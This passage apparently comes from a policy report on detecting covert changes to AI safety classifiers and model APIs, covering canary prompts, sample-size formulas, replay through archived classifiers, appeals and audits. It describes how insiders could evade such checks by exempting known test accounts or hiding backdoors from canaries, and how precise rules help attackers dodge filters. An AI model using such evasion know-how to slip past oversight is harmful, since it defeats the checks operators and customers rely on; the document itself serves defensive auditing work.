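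Choosing canaries more cleverly can reduce the number needed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for language models that looks for "border inputs", prompts for which the most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. A tiny change to the model can greatly alter its output on these prompts. In tests, the method was about as accurate as methods that need more access to the model, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the output.

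The same idea should work for classifiers, using texts that score close to the threshold as canaries. If a change altered 20% of the verdicts on such texts, 14 canaries would bring the chance of missing it below 5%. But harmless maintenance would change some of these verdicts too, so the operator would also need canaries far from the threshold, whose verdicts should never change.

Customers can run similar tests from outside, though they may not learn what a change means. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests to 189 model services from 10 providers for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities the models assigned to a single next token and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda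 and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

Those changes may all have been ordinary maintenance, but a customer could not have distinguished them from tampering. If a provider published the date and purpose of each change, customers could more easily notice unexplained ones.

### Detecting weaker answers

Canaries with a known verdict do not show whether a provider is secretly making answers worse. To find that out, a tester needs tasks with answers that a program can check, such as coding problems with automatic tests, and has to compare success rates. If the normal rate is p₁ and the weakened rate is p₂, the number of trials needed in each group is roughly

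n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 70%, n is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 training runs on each side. The pixel-art complaint against Claude had one on each side.

The calculation assumes that every task in the test group triggers the weakening. If only one in ten does, the average success rate falls from 80% to 79%, and the tester needs about 25,600 trials per group. A tester who suspects that a particular subject triggers the weakening can avoid needing this many trials by writing pairs of equally difficult tasks, one that mentions the subject and one that does not.

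Testing more often produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run every hour, would raise more than one a day on average. The study of the 189 services reported a change only when its measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above the running average. A rule this strict suits a measure with little noise, but it would miss most falls in task success.

### Changes too narrow for these tests

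Neither test is likely to find the narrow ban from the earlier example, which blocked 90 of 10 million daily requests. With 300 canaries drawn from ordinary traffic, the chance of missing the ban is about 99.7%, and the operator would need about 330,000 canaries to reduce that chance to 5%. Weakened answers on a subject that rare would be equally hard to find. Canaries on the right subject would find the ban, but they would not find a backdoor unless they contained its trigger.

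A change aimed at one customer is even harder to find from outside, because the classifier will still return the correct verdict on canaries sent from any other account, however many are sent. An insider who knows which accounts the provider uses for testing can also exempt them from a change, so canaries sent from those accounts would not reveal it.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for providers that might cheat in this way. The tester compares a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model the provider should be running. The queries have no recognisable pattern, so the provider can't easily spot them and send them to the genuine model. This supports sending canaries from ordinary accounts, mixed in with normal work. The full method requires a trusted copy, so a customer can't use it on a private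 classifier, but an auditor who held a copy might adapt it.

Customers could also send the same canaries from their own accounts and compare verdicts. If only one company's canaries were blocked, that company would probably be under different rules. The canaries would have to be harmless, because ones that deserve a flag could damage the accounts' standing, so the comparison would reveal extra blocking but not a secret exemption. A customer with a secret exemption would also have no reason to take part.

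### Replaying requests through an archived version

The operator can do better by keeping an archived copy of the previous classifier and running real requests through both versions. To find a secret ban, it only needs to run the flagged requests through the old version. In the earlier example, that would be 10,185 requests a day, which would take about 0.1% of the compute needed to recheck all traffic.

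Suppose an honest update had also made the classifier flag 500 harmless requests that the old version let through. The replay would show 590 new flags, 90 of them about the banned subject. A random sample of 200 new flags would include about 30 on that subject, compared with fewer than two in a sample of all flags. A reviewer could then ask why a change meant for vaccine questions was blocking, say, criticism of a ministry.

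Requests covered by a secret exemption are never flagged, so replaying flagged requests won't reveal it. The operator has to rerun unflagged requests through the approved classifier, which takes much more computation. Each day, it could replay every request from a random 1% of accounts without using the exemption list, then check whether anyone had approved exemptions for the accounts whose requests should have been flagged. If it chose a different 1% each day until it had covered them all, it would check every account within 100 days.

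Replay requires the text of the requests, which the provider normally discards for zero-retention customers. The operator could run both versions while it still has the text and store only the differences. Either way, the team that looks after the archived copy should not be able to change the live one. Replay, like recomputing verdicts, can't detect a hidden function that was already in the archived copy.

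### Reasons and appeals as evidence

A customer who gets a machine-readable reason with each refusal can count refusals by category and notice a sudden increase, although Bricken and colleagues warn that Fable 5's refusals may arrive without one. Categories are also too broad to reveal a narrow ban. A refusal notice could be more useful as evidence if it also included codes for the policy version and the rule that triggered it. Customers would not need to read the rule. If several found that the same new rule was blocking harmless work, they could give its code to an auditor who was allowed to read the rule's text.

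Appeals can help staff find a banned subject that canaries miss. Suppose 1% of wrongly blocked users appeal. In the example, the subject would produce about one appeal every three years before the ban and about 27 a month after it. Nobody would notice this increase in the total, because other subjects produce some 3,000 appeals a month, but it would be obvious if staff sorted appeals by subject and looked for sudden increases.

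However, some people are less likely to appeal than others. Someone blocked for writing about a government may not want to draw further attention, and users can't appeal an answer that they don't know the provider has made worse. The team that reviews appeals should be separate from the team that wrote the rule, which may dismiss evidence of its own mistake.

### Embedded evaluators, auditors and government testers

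An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company and can see its systems in use. An evaluator with access to change records and permission to send requests from unannounced accounts could notice a change soon after it happened. But the company controls what the evaluator can see, and an evaluator who can read flagged conversations is one more person an intelligence service might recruit. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, lists the risks and controls for different kinds of outside access to AI models in a matrix that it says is not exhaustive.

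An auditor visits less often but can review the whole record of changes. A provider might return billions of verdicts a year but make only a few hundred policy changes, so checking every approval is realistic. The auditor should also compare the policy hashes in the verdict logs with the approved ones, because a change that bypassed approval would not be in the record.

Companies already accept some outside review. Anthropic has security certifications that require audits, but a general security certificate is not evidence that anyone examined the company's exemption list. Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its models and intends to have outsiders review them. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve the reviewers it chooses. This makes it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer, and the same arrangement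 would suit an audit of classifiers.

Government testers may have classified knowledge of threats that a private auditor lacks. Anthropic has promised to provide staff to work with them while they test new models and safeguards before release. But a test before release can't detect later changes, and a government that asked for a change is not a neutral judge of it. A private auditor who reports to the company's board is not neutral about changes the company wants, so a provider would be better protected with both than with only one.

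### What an operator can disclose safely

The main objection to this openness is that someone who knows the exact rules and threshold can defeat the filter by writing requests that fall just outside them. Anthropic withholds details of the biological threats it considers most important because it does not want to encourage attempts. People might even learn a dangerous technique from a rule that describes it precisely enough for a classifier to recognise.

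Most of the evidence of tampering is in records that would help an attacker much less than the text and the threshold would. A public entry could give the date of a change, the category, the reason, the teams that approved it, whether it applied to all accounts or only some, and the false positive rate before and after. The auditor would see the text and the threshold in confidence. Publishing the list of categories would reveal little, because users can already learn many of them from refusals.

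Even a short entry could help an attacker by revealing that a filter had just been loosened. The operator could delay such entries by a few weeks, or group several changes together, while showing each one to the auditor immediately. The operator should also publish how many accounts have exemptions, by type and length. Those totals would not identify a customer or help anyone write a jailbreak, but an auditor could detect a secret exemption by finding more exemptions in the live system than the operator had published.
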